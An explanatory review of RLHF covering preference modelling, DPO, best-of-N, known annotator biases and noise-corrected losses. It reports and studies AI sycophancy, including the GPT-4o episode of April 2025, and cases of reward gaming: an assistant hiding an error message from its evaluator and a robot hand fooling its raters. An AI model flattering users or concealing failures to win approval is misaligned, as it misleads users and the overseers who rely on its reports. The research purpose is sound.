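# Correcting Known Distortions in Human Feedback: Modeling the Error, Reweighting the Data or Adjusting the Outputs

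## How do human comparisons train a language model, and where can a correction act?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training language models on people's judgments of their answers. An annotator reads two answers to the same prompt and marks the one they think is better. Training on many of these choices steers the model toward the kind of answer people tend to prefer. Standard RLHF treats every choice as evidence of quality, but annotators make mistakes. Some are accidents, while others reflect biases that researchers already know about, such as a preference for longer answers or for answers that agree with the user. A developer's options for handling a known bias depend on how the training works.

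### From comparisons to a reward

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual template, which OpenAI used to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote example answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on them. Contractors then ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, and the team split each ranking into pairs (nine answers give 36 pairs). The team trained a second network to predict which answer in each pair the contractors preferred, then used another 31,000 prompts to train the language model to write answers that this network scored highly. Contractors preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was over 100 times larger.

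Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format, and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The preference stage mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, which are also the qualities where annotators' habits can most influence their judgments.

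Each unit of data is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the answer the annotator preferred. Annotators often give more detail than a binary choice. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, describes an eight-point scale running from a strong preference for one answer to a strong preference for the other, which the developers reduced to a binary label before training. The label records only which answer the annotator preferred, so the "chosen" answer is not necessarily good, and both answers may be wrong.

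Turning labels into scores requires an assumption about how people choose. The common one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a hidden number, its reward r, and makes the choice depend on the gap between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)) is the logistic function, which converts log-odds into a probability. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%. A gap of 1.0 gives odds of e to 1 (about 2.7 to 1), or 73%, and a gap of 2.0 gives 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change the probability, so only the difference between them matters.

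The model already predicts a good deal of disagreement. Two annotators who both follow the formula on a pair with a gap of 1.0 pick the same answer only 61% of the time. InstructGPT's training labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. A disagreement between two people is therefore weak evidence that either of them made a mistake.

A reward model is usually a language model with its last layer swapped for one that outputs a single number. Training adjusts it to minimize, over all pairs, the loss

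−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

Suppose 100 people compare responses A and B, and 73 choose A. The loss on that pair is lowest when A's reward exceeds B's by about 1.0, which is the log-odds of a 73 to 27 vote. Anything that changes the vote share also changes the learned reward gap by a corresponding amount, whether the cause is the responses' quality, their length or the labelers' fatigue.

Two extra parameters describe imperfect annotators. The rationality parameter κ multiplies the reward gap, so that P = σ(κ(r(A) − r(B))). At κ = 0 the choice is a coin toss, and at κ = 2 a gap of 1.0 produces an 88% preference. Labels alone cannot separate κ from the scale of the rewards, since halving κ and doubling every reward leaves all the probabilities as they were. Standard training sets κ to 1. The flip rate η is the probability that the recorded label is the reverse of the true preference:

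P(label favors A) = (1 − η) · P(A preferred to B) + η · P(B preferred to A)

A finite κ describes annotators who are inconsistent on close calls but get the obvious ones right, while a constant η means that a fixed share of labels is wrong even where one answer is clearly better.

### From a reward to a policy

The policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers, written π(y|x) for answer y to prompt x. Training looks for the policy that maximizes

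expected reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The reference policy π_ref is the model before preference training. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution differs from another and is zero when they match. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the KL penalty. It keeps the policy near the answers on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports that too much optimization against a reward model eventually hurts performance on the true objective.

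The penalized problem has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Each answer's new probability is its old probability times the exponential of its reward over β, rescaled by Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. A smaller β means stronger optimization. Suppose the reference policy produces two answers equally often, and their rewards differ by 1.0. Considering only those two, β = 1 gives the better-scoring answer 73% of the probability, the same rate at which annotators prefer it. At β = 0.5 it gets 88%. At β = 0.1 the odds in its favor are e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1.

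Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible answer, which takes too much computation for a real model. Developers who use reinforcement learning instead approach the solution step by step. The policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy's probability toward high-scoring answers.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut around both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. Rearranging the exact solution expresses the reward through the policy:

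r(x,y) = β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The awkward term Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when one answer's reward is subtracted from the other's. Putting the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss leaves a loss on the policy itself:

−log σ( β log(π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)) )

The policy also serves as the reward model, and ordinary supervised training on the pairs is enough. Rafailov and colleagues also show that the update weights each pair by how badly the policy's implied rewards currently misorder it relative to the label. This helps when the labels are right, but it also gives a mislabeled pair a large weight, because a good policy will rank the two responses opposite to the label.

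Best-of-N leaves the model's weights unchanged. The system draws N answers from the reference policy and returns the one the reward model scores highest. N plays the role of β, and a larger N means stronger optimization. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) gives an upper bound on the resulting divergence from the reference policy, log N − (N − 1)/N, which is 0.64 for four answers and 3.17 for 64. Researchers often treat this bound as the exact value, but *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit. Under certain conditions, best-of-N approaches the same penalized optimum as reinforcement learning, so switching between the two does little to correct errors in the reward.

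Papers use the letter β for different quantities. In every formula here, β means penalty strength, as it does for Rafailov and colleagues and for Ouyang and colleagues. Aminian and colleagues use β for the inverse of penalty strength. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, and Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, use β for what is κ here, a property of the annotator rather than of the training. A smaller β can therefore mean stronger optimization, weaker optimization or a less reliable annotator, depending on the paper.

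### Four things that go by the name of noise

Annotators sometimes choose the wrong answer by mistake. In *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Casper, Davies and colleagues (2023) attribute such mistakes to limited time, fading attention and payment per example, which gives people a reason to cut corners. If the mistakes are independent and random, and the error rate η is below one half, the majority still favors the better answer, and more labels make that majority clearer. But more labels alone do not correct the size of the reward gap between the two answers. With η = 0.1, a true 73% preference appears as 68%, and a reward model with unlimited data learns a gap of 0.78 instead of the true 1.0.

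A bias that annotators share differs from random error because it can favor one answer even when both are equally good. Suppose two answers are equally good, one is longer, and annotators in general credit the longer one with an extra 1.0 of reward. Then 73% of them choose it, and hiring another thousand annotators only makes the estimate of 73% more precise. *BA-DPO* (Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi, 2026) represents this with a perceived reward, which is the true reward plus a bias term that applies only to answers with the attribute in question. Adjusting κ or η can't replace that term, because both formulas give 50% at any setting when the true gap is zero. A model of the annotator that contains only random error can therefore fit the 73% only by assigning the longer answer a higher true reward.

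Annotators can share errors about more than superficial features such as length. Horter and colleagues use a classic psychology example in which people read about Linda, a former student activist. Most then judge it more probable that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement than that she is a bank teller, which is impossible. Asking more people would mostly repeat the mistake, and having the same annotators evaluate the finished model would not expose their bias. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early application of the method to text, called that kind of evaluation perilous, since a good result shows only that the model has fitted its raters.

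Some of the apparent noise in comparisons comes from people wanting different things. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) describe a hypothetical college-admissions assistant whose users compare answers with and without information about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. If 80% of users have high incomes and prefer other content, while the rest prefer the grant information, the reward model learns a reward about 1.4 lower for mentioning the grant. This gap doesn't depend on how badly the other 20% need the money, because a comparison records only which answer won, not by how much. With more data, the estimate converges to a voting result. They prove that a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the pooled comparisons ranks answers by their Borda count, the average rate at which an answer beats the alternatives.

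Raters also disagree for reasons other than circumstances. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) lists ambiguous language and differences of interpretation alongside plural values. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), a study of safety testing for mental-health AI, the disagreement was normative and came from the frameworks that raters applied. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) point out that "helpful" can mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. They add that some people have no opinion and answer because the task requires it. In the two datasets they examined, annotators' inconsistency was skewed in particular directions, so such answers may not average out as slips do.

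Finally, an annotator may judge sensibly without seeing everything that matters. Lang and colleagues describe an assistant that installs software, hits an error and hides the error message. A user comparing two logs prefers the one that shows no error. In their formal model, the annotator forms a belief about what happened from what is visible, then compares the rewards expected under that belief. Even with infinitely many comparisons, standard training then produces a policy that looks best to the annotator. Casper and colleagues recount a robotics case in which people judged a grasping hand from two-dimensional images, and the hand learned to move between the viewer and the object instead of toward the object. The annotators need to see what the images leave out, because neither more labels of the same kind nor more careful judgment supplies that information.

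### Where a correction can act

A vote of 73 to 27 looks the same whichever of these causes produced it. A developer who believes one of them affected the votes can intervene at four points in the pipeline.

- The assumed model of the annotator. The developer replaces plain Bradley-Terry with a formula that includes the distortion, such as a flip rate or a bias term, so that the fit assigns part of the vote to the distortion and only the rest to reward.
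- The weight or content of each pair. The formula stays the same, but suspect pairs count for less or drop out, or the developer rewrites the answers so that they no longer differ in the attribute that causes trouble.
- The learned reward. After fitting, the developer estimates how much of the score comes from the unwanted attribute and subtracts it before anything optimizes against that score.
- The final outputs. Training runs as usual, and the developer changes how the system generates, selects or edits its answers.

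Some corrections fit more than one category. Lowering κ for a suspect pair, as Horter and colleagues do, formally changes the annotator model, but it also acts as a weight because the pair then has less influence on the reward. DPO has no separate reward model to adjust, so anyone who uses it has to make the correction in the loss, in the data or after training.

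## Which errors in human feedback are known, and why does training enlarge them?

Researchers have found that preference data favor longer answers, lists, jargon, agreement with the user and a confident tone. Most of these biases are small in the labels, often within ten percentage points of an even split. Training can enlarge them at two stages. The reward model may give more weight to a favored attribute than annotators did, and optimization then shifts the policy toward answers that have it.

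### Length and formatting

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) looked for a length bias in three open datasets by counting how often the longer answer won. In WebGPT, a question-answering dataset with human labels, annotators chose the longer answer 55.7% of the time. The longer answer won in 59.6% of pairs of technical answers from Stack Exchange and 63.1% of pairs in a set of synthetic conversations. Only the WebGPT figure describes annotators, because the Stack Exchange labels come from upvotes and the synthetic labels depend on which answer a model wrote when instructed, for example, to be unhelpful.

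The preference for longer answers varies widely in strength. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen answers averaged 956 characters and rejected ones 940. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, people favored length most often in Hindi, where annotators judging relevance picked the longer answer 85.6% of the time. A length correction tuned on one dataset could be far too strong or too weak for another. Length correction also matters when comparing models. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that controlling for length substantially reorders model rankings based on crowdsourced votes.

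A preference for longer answers isn't necessarily a mistake, since the extra text may be useful. *JudgmentBench* (2026) shows how hard it is to separate length from quality. The team generated outputs of deliberately different quality, and the better output was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. Annotators preferred it 66.9% of the time, which could reflect its quality or its length. Twelve annotators then returned to compare the excellent outputs with new, longer outputs of lower intended quality. The team warns that this comparison doesn't isolate length bias either, because the longer outputs may contain more useful analysis and regenerating them may have changed their quality in other ways.

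Formatting has a similar problem. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a pooled preference dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer used a list or similar structure, it was the preferred answer 65.5% of the time. When only one used jargon, the figure was 54.4%. To test whether people liked the attributes themselves, the team rewrote answers to add one attribute at a time, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and collected three human judgments on each of 100 pairs per attribute. People liked added structure even more than the original labels suggested, but they liked jargon less, so some of jargon's apparent appeal may have come from other features of those answers.

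### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency to seek approval in unwanted ways, for example by agreeing with a user's mistake. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for its source in 15,000 pairs of answers from a helpfulness dataset that Anthropic collected. GPT-4 labeled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression used those labels to predict which answer people preferred, and it was right on 71.3% of held-out pairs, about as accurate as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data. No single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though not always first. Truthfulness also made an answer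 more likely to be preferred.

The same team then assembled 266 misconceptions and compared an answer that agreed with each one to an answer that explained why it was wrong. To make the agreeing answers persuasive, they generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. Crowdworkers without internet access usually preferred the truthful answer, but less reliably on the harder misconceptions. These workers had not written the prompts, so the agreeing answers couldn't have flattered them, which suggests that a convincing argument for something false is enough to cause errors. The reward model for Claude 2, an Anthropic model of the time, scored the agreeing answer higher on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the alternative was a correction without an explanation, it scored the agreeing answer higher 95% of the time.

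Later work qualifies the claim that preference data teach sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) rechecks three datasets, including Anthropic's, with a grader that considers whether the user's claim was valid. Chosen answers were somewhat more validating on average than rejected ones, but ties were common, and the largest differences often appeared where agreement was appropriate. A correction that penalized all agreement would therefore penalize many answers that annotators were right to prefer.

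Annotators' choices are also only one possible source of the behavior. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints from five model families, ranging from pretrained models to released versions. Dropping a stated answer when the user objects was largely absent from the pretrained models but present in every checkpoint that had gone through later training. Later training includes supervised fine-tuning on example answers as well as preference training, so the result cannot be attributed to preference labels alone.

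### Confident tone

People may reasonably prefer long answers or lists, but whether an answer contains a factual error doesn't depend on preference. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) tested whether an answer's tone affects how well annotators spot factual errors. The researchers gave models hidden instructions to respond cautiously or authoritatively, or in simple or complex language, and collected 1,500 outputs. Separate groups of crowdworkers rated overall quality, marked errors and rated how assertive each answer sounded. To estimate the true error rates, the researchers checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error.

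Crowdworkers missed factual errors overall, and they missed more in assertive answers. They also reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, although the researchers' own check found fewer. Of these biases, this is the clearest case of a mistake shared by annotators, because the study compares their judgments with a separate estimate of the truth. A weakness of that estimate is that the people who made it also designed the experiment.

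Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and overall quality scores. Assertiveness may raise the scores, or good answers may sound more assertive. In ratings of 900 outputs from an earlier part of the study, refusing to answer lowered the overall score most, and factual errors lowered it much less, possibly because anyone can see a refusal, while checking a fact takes work. The study also found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. This is only preliminary evidence that RLHF was responsible, because the models differed in many other ways.

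### A proposed effect of annotators' working conditions

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that annotators' temporary state can also shift their labels. Annotators who spend long periods on distressing material may come to prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. Many annotators work for the same vendors under the same conditions, so their preferences could shift in the same direction.

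The proposal relies mostly on reports of psychological strain among content moderators and safety labelers. It has no supporting preference data, and its numbers are illustrative. If 20% of labels came from strained annotators whose choices had shifted by 15 percentage points, an even split would become 53 to 47. Shared conditions would also make the shift harder to measure. For example, if 1,000 annotators worked in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, they would provide about as much information as 48 independent annotators. The planned pilot study would test whether the proposed measurements of emotional style are reliable, but not whether annotators' state caused any difference between models.

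### How a reward model exaggerates a small leaning

A rule that always picks the longer answer matches WebGPT's labels only 55.7% of the time. Yet when Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on those labels, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 among answers to the same prompt. The correlations for the Stack Exchange and synthetic data were 0.55 and 0.67.

To find out why, the team followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data. The reward model stayed close to undecided on most pairs. When it became confident, it tended to favor the longer response, and this was true of the great majority of its confident mistakes. Length is easy for a network to detect, while whatever determined the annotators' choices in the other pairs was apparently much harder to learn. The reward model therefore relied on length more than the annotators had.

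Bharadwaj and colleagues found a similar gap with their rewritten pairs. Across length, structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, the attribute's presence correlated on average at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs for vagueness and jargon. Their preferences were much closer to people's on structure, which people also liked, and they favored sycophantic answers about as often as people did.

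Replacing annotators with AI judges can make these errors larger. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that the language models they tested as judges picked the sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In PRIMEAPE, when annotators called a tie and an AI judge did not, the judge picked the longer answer in 68.7% of cases. But some small models in that benchmark favored length slightly less than people did.

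Reinforcement learning then trains the model to raise these exaggerated scores. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, it lengthened answers in all three settings, most of all on WebGPT, where the average rose from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words). When the team compared answers of similar length from before and after training, an estimated 2% of the reward gain remained on WebGPT, 27% on the synthetic conversations and 53% on Stack Exchange.

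They also replaced the learned reward with one based only on how close an answer came to a target length. On WebGPT, simulated annotators preferred the resulting answers to those of the reference policy 56% of the time, compared with 58% for ordinary RLHF. The simulated annotators may have preferred longer answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the longest of eight answers from the reference policy won only 48% of comparisons, even though these answers were longer than the ones from length-only training.

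### How optimization multiplies a reward gap

Even a reward model that copied annotators' preferences exactly would lead to amplification. Suppose annotators choose answers with some attribute over otherwise equal answers by 60 to 40. The Bradley-Terry model turns this into a reward gap of log(60/40), or about 0.405. Under the exact solution to the penalized training problem, the odds that the policy's answer has the attribute grow by a factor of

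exp(0.405/β) = 1.5^(1/β)

At β = 1 the factor is 1.5, so a policy that started at 50% ends at 60%, which matches the annotators' votes. At β = 0.1 the factor is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58, and the rate rises from 50% to about 98%. An attribute that started at 10% would reach about 87%.

The table applies the same calculation to leanings of different sizes. It assumes that each attribute starts at 50%, that the answers are otherwise equal, and that the whole leaning becomes reward for the attribute.

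| Share of labels favoring the attribute | Example of a leaning this size | Policy's rate at β = 1 | At β = 0.5 | At β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53% | Strained annotators (hypothetical) | 53% | 56% | 77% |
| 56% | Longer answers, WebGPT | 56% | 62% | 92% |
| 60% | Longer answers, Stack Exchange upvotes | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 65.5% | Structured answers, Skywork | 65.5% | 78% | 99.8% |

A β of 0.1 is not extreme, since Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 as their standard setting. But real training only approximates the exact solution, so these figures show which way training pushes a model rather than how the finished model will behave.

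Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, extend the analysis to answers that differ in other ways too. (Their β is the inverse of the one in the formulas below.) Let g be 1 for an answer with the attribute and 0 for an answer without it. Their covariance theorem gives the change in the attribute's rate on a prompt x:

rate after training − rate before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x)

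The covariance is taken over answers from the reference policy, and Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the same answers. The rate rises when answers with the attribute tend to have larger values of exp(r/β), even if annotators weren't thinking about the attribute.

For an attribute that is either present or absent, the formula becomes

change in rate = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z(x)

Here p is the rate before training, m₁ is the average of exp(r/β) among answers with the attribute, and m₀ is the average among answers without it. In the 60:40 example at β = 0.1, m₁ is about 58, m₀ is 1 and Z(x) is about 29, so the rate rises by 48 percentage points. The factor p(1 − p) is zero if the reference policy always or never produces the attribute, so optimization can't increase agreement with a particular false claim if the model never agreed with it before training.

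When optimization is weak, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and the change is approximately

p(1 − p) · (average reward with the attribute − average reward without it) / β

Under the resulting mean-gap condition, weak optimization increases the attribute if answers that have it receive a higher average reward. Stronger optimization gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers, which can reduce the attribute instead. Suppose every answer that agrees with a user's false belief has a reward of 1, while 90% of the correcting answers have a reward of 0 and the other 10% have a reward of 5. Agreement has the higher average reward, 1.0 against 0.5. Weak optimization (β = 10) raises the rate of agreement from 50% to 51%. Stronger optimization (β = 1) cuts it to 15%, because the corrections with a reward of 5 now receive most of the weight.

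Best-of-N follows a similar rule, but only the ranking of the answers matters. Shapira and colleagues replace exp(r/β) with a power of each answer's reward quantile, the share of reference answers that score no higher. A tiny reward gap can therefore have a large effect when the answers' rewards don't otherwise differ. If half of the reference answers have the favored attribute, best-of-6 returns one without it only when all six lack it, which has a probability of 1/64. The returned answer therefore has the attribute about 98% of the time, as in the 60:40 example, and a 51:49 preference would produce the same result.

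### Why a biased majority is not enough

The next step is to connect the reward gap to annotators' votes. The relevant votes are on mixed pairs, in which one answer agrees with the user's false belief and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues define a mixed-pair bias statistic, B, which averages the log-odds of preferring the agreeing answer over all such pairs:

B = average of log(P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred))

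If annotators' choices fit the Bradley-Terry model exactly, and the reward model has unlimited data and capacity, B equals the average reward gap. Weak optimization then makes the policy more sycophantic if B is positive.

Averaging log-odds differs from counting votes, because a few lopsided defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat the corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are so bad that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of all comparisons, but

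B = 0.9 × 0.405 + 0.1 × (−4.595) ≈ −0.09

Most labels favor agreement, yet agreeing answers have the lower average reward, so weak optimization makes the policy slightly less sycophantic. With stronger optimization, at β = 0.1, the same rewards raise agreement from 50% to about 98%, because the policy almost never gives the terrible agreeing answers and gives the other agreeing answers more often. The difference in average reward predicts whether agreement will rise or fall only when optimization is weak.

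Real preferences may also fail to fit the Bradley-Terry model. Shapira and colleagues construct a four-answer example in which B is about 0.32 but the learned reward gap is about −0.07. They prove a limit on how far the two can diverge:

average reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

In this bound, ε is the reward model's average error in predicting the vote shares on mixed pairs, and both the true and the predicted shares lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an average error of 2 percentage points and shares between 10% and 90%, the subtracted term is 0.22. A consistent 60:40 preference for agreement makes B about 0.41, so the bound would still guarantee a positive gap.

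The theorems do not explain why annotators would prefer answers that agree with the user. Shapira and colleagues suggest that annotators may like answers that feel supportive, or may share the user's mistaken belief. If shared beliefs matter, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers. Shapira and colleagues do not test this conjecture.

### Testing the prediction on reward models

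Shapira and colleagues tested whether reward gaps occur in practice. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with three open reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, all trained on human comparisons.

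The agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, regardless of size. It was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer than when the user tentatively suggested an answer.

The team then divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N with a different language model. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often on prompts where the gap favored agreement, and less often where it favored correction. The same language model was also more sycophantic after reinforcement learning than at its supervised starting point.

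The 30 to 40% figure may reflect differences in length or warmth as well as agreement, because the agreeing and correcting answers were generated with different instructions. The prompts also come from a set built to mislead, so the figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. A few prompts contain no real factual error, such as one that asks for the model's favorite color and suggests blue.

On most prompts the gap favored correction, which may help explain the mixed results that Sharma and colleagues had reported. Best-of-N sampling with the Claude 2 reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy they measured, while some kinds increased during reinforcement learning. An imperfect reward model can also reduce sycophancy but still leave a lot of it. For the hardest misconceptions, the team told a model to be sycophantic and used the reward model to select the best of 4,096 answers.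 About 75% of the selected answers were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% when the team used an ideal reward model that always preferred the truth.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A deployed product showed the same kind of failure in 2025. On April 25, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began rolling the update back on April 28 and described the episode in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (April 2025) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2025).

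In its early assessment, OpenAI blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial, including an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that together the changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and it acknowledged that user ratings can favor agreeable answers. The users who gave these ratings had also written the prompts, and Shapira and colleagues expect this arrangement to produce the most sycophancy. The episode is consistent with their conjecture but doesn't confirm it, because OpenAI had changed several things at once.

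OpenAI released the update after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no deployment evaluation that specifically tracked sycophancy. The user trial could not have made up for this, because it relied on the same kind of approval that had gone into the reward.

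## Can a corrected loss undo random mislabeling?

Random mislabeling is the simplest annotator error to correct. A developer who knows how often labels are reversed can change the loss so that, with enough data, training recovers the true preference rates. These corrections work well in experiments where researchers flip labels at random. They are less dependable when the flip rate is unknown or people genuinely disagree. They also strengthen any existing bias toward longer or more agreeable answers.

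### What random flips do to a reward gap

The basic flip model uses the same flip rate, η, for every pair. If p is the true preference for answer A over answer B, the share of labels favoring A is

q = η + (1 − 2η)p

Suppose 90% of annotators truly prefer A and η is 0.2. A's share of the labels is then 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.74. Standard training learns a reward gap of 1.05 from these labels, less than half of the true 2.20.

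Random flips shrink large gaps more than small ones:

| True preference | Share of labels at η = 0.2 | True reward gap | Learned gap | Fraction of the gap that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 | 59% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 | 1.05 | 48% |
| 99% | 79.4% | 4.60 | 1.35 | 29% |

At this flip rate, no answer can win more than 80% of the labels, which limits every learned gap to 1.39. The flips remove a larger share of the penalty for a serious error that nearly everyone would reject than of the penalty for a slight flaw in style. A smaller β can't fix this, because it magnifies every gap by the same factor.

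### Forward and backward correction

Christiano, Leike and colleagues allowed for random mistakes in an early and influential study of preference learning, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on people's comparisons of short video clips, and their reward model assumed a 10% chance that a person answers at random. Half of all random answers are right, so this is the same as a flip rate of 5%. They reasoned that people make some mistakes even when the difference between the clips is extreme, where the Bradley-Terry model predicts almost none. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) notes that the 2017 paper didn't explain the choice of 10%, and estimates the rate from data instead.

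This is an example of forward correction. The model predicts the true preference, the flip rate converts that prediction into an expected share of labels, and the loss compares this share with the actual labels. If Δ is the reward of the chosen answer minus the reward of the rejected one, the loss is

−log[(1 − η)σ(Δ) + ησ(−Δ)]

In the example, a prediction of 0.90 becomes 0.74, which matches the data, so the loss is lowest at the true gap.

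Backward correction adjusts the loss instead of the prediction. Let ℓ(A) be the ordinary loss for a label favoring A, and ℓ(B) the loss for a label favoring B. The corrected loss for a label favoring A is

[(1 − η)ℓ(A) − ηℓ(B)] / (1 − 2η)

Natarajan and colleagues introduced this approach for two classes in 2013, and *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise* (Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, 2016) extended it to many classes.

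If the true label favors A and the model gives A a probability of 0.9, the clean loss is 0.105. With η = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.627 for the 80% of labels that favor A and 3.035 for the 20% that favor B. The weighted average is 0.105, the same as the clean loss, but individual corrected losses vary widely and can be negative.

Patrini and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and the right error rates, both corrections have the same best solution as training on clean labels. Backward correction has the stronger guarantee, because its average loss equals the clean loss for every prediction, not only the best one. Yet forward correction usually did better in their experiments. In one test on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, they relabeled 60% of the images in some classes as a similar class, such as trucks as automobiles. Accuracy was 53.6% without correction, 74.3% with backward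 correction and 87.6% with forward correction. They suggest that backward correction may cause numerical problems or make the loss harder to optimize.

The gains were much smaller when errors were equally likely in both directions, which is closer to the flip model for preferences. For movie reviews with positive or negative labels, flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy from 86.7% to 84.6%, and either correction raised it to 85.3%. A classifier only has to identify the more likely label, and symmetric flips don't change which label that is. A correction can help preference training more because that training also uses how much more likely that label is.

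The guarantees are also of little help when data is limited, because a large network can memorize individual wrong labels. *Label Noise* (2023) finds that forward-corrected losses can still overfit in this way, and proposes a lower limit on the training loss. If η is 0.2 and true preferences are unanimous, even a perfect model has an average forward loss of 0.50 on the noisy labels, so a training loss below that suggests memorization.

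### The versions for preference training

Researchers have adapted these ideas to reward models and DPO. In DPO, Δ is the reward gap implied by the policy, and the formulas are otherwise the same.

Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses label smoothing. It replaces a label that fully favors the chosen answer with one that gives the rejected answer a weight of η:

−(1 − η) log σ(Δ) − η log σ(−Δ)

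Smoothing discourages extreme confidence, because at η = 0.2 a single label stops widening the gap once the predicted preference reaches 80%. But it mixes the labels with their opposites a second time instead of undoing the flips. In the example, this turns the 74% into 0.8 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 0.26 ≈ 64% and reduces the learned gap to 0.59, which is further from the true 2.20 than with no correction.

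Smoothing can still be useful on limited data. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) proposes weighting each possible label by its probability of being the true one, and reports that this clearly outperforms the unbiased loss of Natarajan and colleagues in practice. When both classes have the same error rate η, the weights for a single label are 1 − η and η, which is label smoothing.

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply backward correction to DPO. Their loss, rDPO, is

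[−(1 − η) log σ(Δ) + η log σ(−Δ)] / (1 − 2η)

The rDPO loss is the cDPO loss with the sign of the second term reversed and the total divided by 1 − 2η. The paper's analysis of a simplified class of policies suggests that rDPO needs about 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many pairs as DPO would need with clean labels. That is 2.8 times as many at a flip rate of 20%, and 25 times as many at 40%.

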